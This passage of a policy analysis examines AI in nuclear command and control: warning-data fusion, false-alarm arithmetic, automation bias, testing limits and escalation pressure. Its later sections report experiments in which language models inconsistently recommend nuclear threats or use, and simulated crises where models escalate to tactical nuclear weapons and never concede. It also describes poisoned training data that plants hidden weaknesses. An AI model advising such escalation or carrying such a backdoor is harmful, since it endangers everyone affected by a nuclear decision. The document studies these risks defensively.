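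Cotton's position is that machines should inform the decisions people make. This closely matches the Biden-Xi statement. It also fits the posture review, provided that people check the information machines supply, but Cotton does not state that condition in his best-known lines. Nothing Richard said conflicts with Cotton's position, but he does not appear to have stated it himself, either in office or, as far as Grant's summary shows, in his later article with Anshu Roy.

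Vice Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) describes his focus on technology as a continuation of Cotton's. The article's line about a human decision is from Cotton in 2024, so it is not evidence of Correll's view.

Correll's first name can also cause confusion. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll* contains his written answers as nominee for the post that Charles Richard once held. Charles Richard was also a vice admiral when he answered the committee's questions in 2019, so a search for "Vice Admiral Richard" and STRATCOM can return either man. The full name and the year distinguish them.

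## Can a person still judge independently when machines prepare the warning and the options?

A person can judge a machine's warning independently only with information that did not come through the machine and enough time to use it. The rule that AI may inform a nuclear decision as long as a person makes it does not guarantee either condition. Lin describes an extreme case in which software handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, and the national leader then decides. A human is in the loop, but the leader knows only what the software provides about the attack. The practical question is how much of that work software can take over before the leader's decision becomes a formality.

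### The case for using more AI

In January 2025 two defence analysts debated whether the United States should rely more on AI in its nuclear command network, NC3 (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate* transcript, 2025). Sarah Mineiro, founder of Tanagra Enterprises, argued in favour, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued against.

Mineiro would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3, except to release weapons automatically. Her main reason was the volume of data, which she measured in petabytes (millions of gigabytes), far more than any staff could read. Software can classify objects and calculate flight paths faster than people can, which would leave the president more time to think during a missile's 25 to 30 minute flight. She would also use AI for war games and planning before a crisis, when people have time to check the results.

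NORAD already has a tool of this kind, called Pathfinder. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to sit in separate systems, so NORAD could not see it all together. Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster.

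Software cannot bring a missile into a ground radar's view sooner, so the time it can save is limited. AI could save time mainly in combining reports and preparing options. Warning before any launch could save far more time, but it depends on judging what an opponent intends to do.

People also make serious mistakes without AI. Scharre recalled that in 2007 the Air Force flew six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and nobody noticed they were missing for 36 hours. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both speakers, replied that an automated alert might have caught the mistake. Scharre agreed that such simple checks could help.

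The two sides also use the word "AI" differently. Mineiro said US warning and attack assessment systems already use AI. Eight months later Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Mishra and Reiner count the rule-based software that identifies missile launches as AI, which probably explains much of the difference.

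### How much one alarm should count

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 1,000,000 assessments. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 assessments.

In 100 million assessments there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

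A second sensor of equal quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about one of the 10,000 false ones. When both sensors raised an alarm, an attack would be under way about 99% of the time.

That result depends on the errors being independent. If one AI model processes both feeds and makes the same mistake on both, the second alarm adds no evidence. Even a small overlap in errors makes the second alarm much weaker evidence, as the third row of this table shows.

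| Alarms raised | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| One sensor | About 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | About 99% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats 1 in 100 of the first's false alarms | About 50% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats all of the first's false alarms | About 1% |

Data fusion can therefore weaken the check that comes from using both infrared satellites and radar. The sensors would still use different physics, but a fault in the shared model could affect both readings, and staff would see what looked like two confirmations. Engineers could reduce this risk by assessing each feed with separate software trained on separate data. They could also show staff each result before the combined one.

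In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer. A realistic tape imitates the data that every sensor would produce in an attack, so the sensors would all appear to agree. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the warning as real. Separate software would not have been enough to catch the error, because somebody had to check information from outside that data.

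Stanislav Petrov judged independently in 1983, when a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. Scharre said at CSIS that Petrov thought a real surprise attack would involve far more missiles, and knew that the satellite system was new and might not work properly. He reported a malfunction.

Outside information changes the estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raised the starting chance in the invented example to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would mean an attack about 91% of the time. AI could also influence that starting estimate. If officials wrongly concluded from an intelligence tool's output that an opponent was preparing to strike, they would be more likely to believe a false radar alarm, even though the tool had never processed radar data.

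### Do trained people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Scharre gave the example of the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its operators were nominally in control, he said, but did not understand the highly automated system they were running.

More reliable software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a warning system had worked well for years, people might scrutinize its output less, including when it failed.

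People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to see how future officers handle AI advice. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

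The cadets were less prone to either error, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what it deserved. The researchers think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. Cadets at West Point differ from the public in many other ways, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

Another experiment found more aversion to following AI than automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers used a close replica of an AI system that helps armed forces choose targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), people were especially reluctant to follow the AI when a strike could cause high collateral damage. They weighed its recommendations more thoughtfully when it gave explanations.

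These results are evidence against the claim that people always defer to machines, but they are only a loose guide to how nuclear staff would behave. Warning teams have more experience than cadets and practise fixed procedures. A survey of about 12 minutes also cannot reproduce the fear and time pressure of a suspected nuclear attack. The president, who makes the decision, may have had much less practice than either group.

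Nuclear staff might dismiss a real alarm because nearly every alarm they had ever seen was false. If the software had worked reliably for years, they might instead trust a false alarm.

The humility that Richard and Roy ask of users is a sensible answer to automation bias, but commanders would need to test whether their staff have it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy fellow proposes testing AI tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Commanders could also plant machine errors in exercises and count how many their staff catch.

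### Errors that are hard to trace or test

At the debate, the moderator, Heather Williams, asked Mineiro whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to a decision that went wrong. "No. You would not," Mineiro replied, but she maintained that the person who makes the decision must be accountable for it.

The difficulty is partly technical. Most modern AI uses neural networks, and Scharre explained that engineers cannot trace a failure in one by reading its code, because its answers come from a vast number of connections. A language model can generate an explanation for its answer, but the explanation may not be the real reason for it.

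A further problem with decisions about war is that often nobody can find out whether the advice was right. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) considers a country that strikes first because an AI system interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack. After the strike, no one can establish whether the attack would have come.

Richard and Roy demand transparent inputs. A record of the sensors, reports and models behind an assessment would let staff see when two apparent confirmations came from the same source. Shanahan similarly wants staff to be required to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He worries that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could shape what nuclear leaders believe without their knowing it. But neither measure would show how a model weighed its inputs or whether its conclusion was right.

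AI for nuclear command is hard to test rigorously because there are no real attacks to test it on. Scharre warned that a system could seem reliable in peacetime, win people's trust and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. He said self-driving cars have improved by driving on real roads and sometimes crashing, but nuclear command cannot tolerate such accidents. Mineiro accepted that training data was a problem. It remains one, although AI models have become much more capable since the debate.

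The best reply is to use AI for tasks where people can check its results. Scharre thought it sensible to have software find mobile missile launchers in images, because people can check whether a launcher is there. Rhombus Power's software does similar work for STRATCOM, according to Flournoy. Scharre called a system that predicts a surprise attack a "terrible application". Richard and Roy were enthusiastic about AI that gathers early indicators, which is closer to predicting an attack, although they were not writing about nuclear command.

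Lin offers a more detailed test. He considers a nuclear use of AI less risky if:

- mistakes would do little harm
- companies already use something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can check it against known facts
- the rest of the system can work without it
- some safeguard would limit the damage if it failed

Predicting which parts will wear out does well on this list. Attack assessment does badly on at least the first, third and fourth points. Richard's proposed model of the NC3 network would do fairly well if it only showed which links had failed, since engineers could check them. If software produced his daily estimate of whether deterrence would hold, it would do badly, because the estimate depends on judging intent, which Lin thinks AI is poorly suited to do.

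An opponent could also tamper with the data. Scharre described "poisoned" training data that creates a hidden weakness while the system appears to work normally. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends simulated attacks on both the AI and its operators. These can find weaknesses that the testers know to look for, but an opponent may have found another. Separate software for each sensor would help too, because an attacker who corrupted one model would not control every feed.

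### What kind of options might language models suggest?

Two experiments in 2026 tested language models on nuclear crises. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varying the wording and the country the model advised. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

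In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the questions. On 24% it recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked once would have no sign that asking again might produce a different answer. Staff could repeat each question to see how much the answers vary, but consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

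In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 used these weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. None of the models ever chose to make a concession.

Neither experiment shows what would happen in a real command post. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison. Payne's game involved fictional states, rules for winning and random accidents that sometimes escalated a player's move. Its deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. Above all, no trained officer read the models' advice and decided whether to follow it. The experiments are evidence about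 the options a language model might offer nuclear staff, and a reason to have planners and lawyers check those options before a crisis.

### When faster warning leaves less time to think

Mineiro assumed that leaders would spend any time that AI saved on thinking. Dennis Phua questions this kind of assumption in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He argues that software can detect and sort unusual activity in seconds, but leaders cannot work out an opponent's intentions much faster than before. An early warning may push them to act while they are still unsure what it means.

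The first steps may be reasonable precautions, such as moving forces or increasing surveillance. But the opponent may see them as preparation for an attack and respond. Leaders then have to interpret that response too. This could happen even if the AI made no mistake.

Phua suggests that before leaders act on an AI warning, they ask whether others can see the response, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that would be hard to undo, and whether it rules out other options before they understand what is happening. He does not want to slow warning down, and he accepts that delay can be dangerous.

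One reason Richard wanted more warning was to put bombers on alert, and that step shows how the questions would apply. Commanders can reverse an alert, but an opponent can probably see it. Commanders could first take steps that are harder to see, such as checking the warning against a source that the AI did not use.
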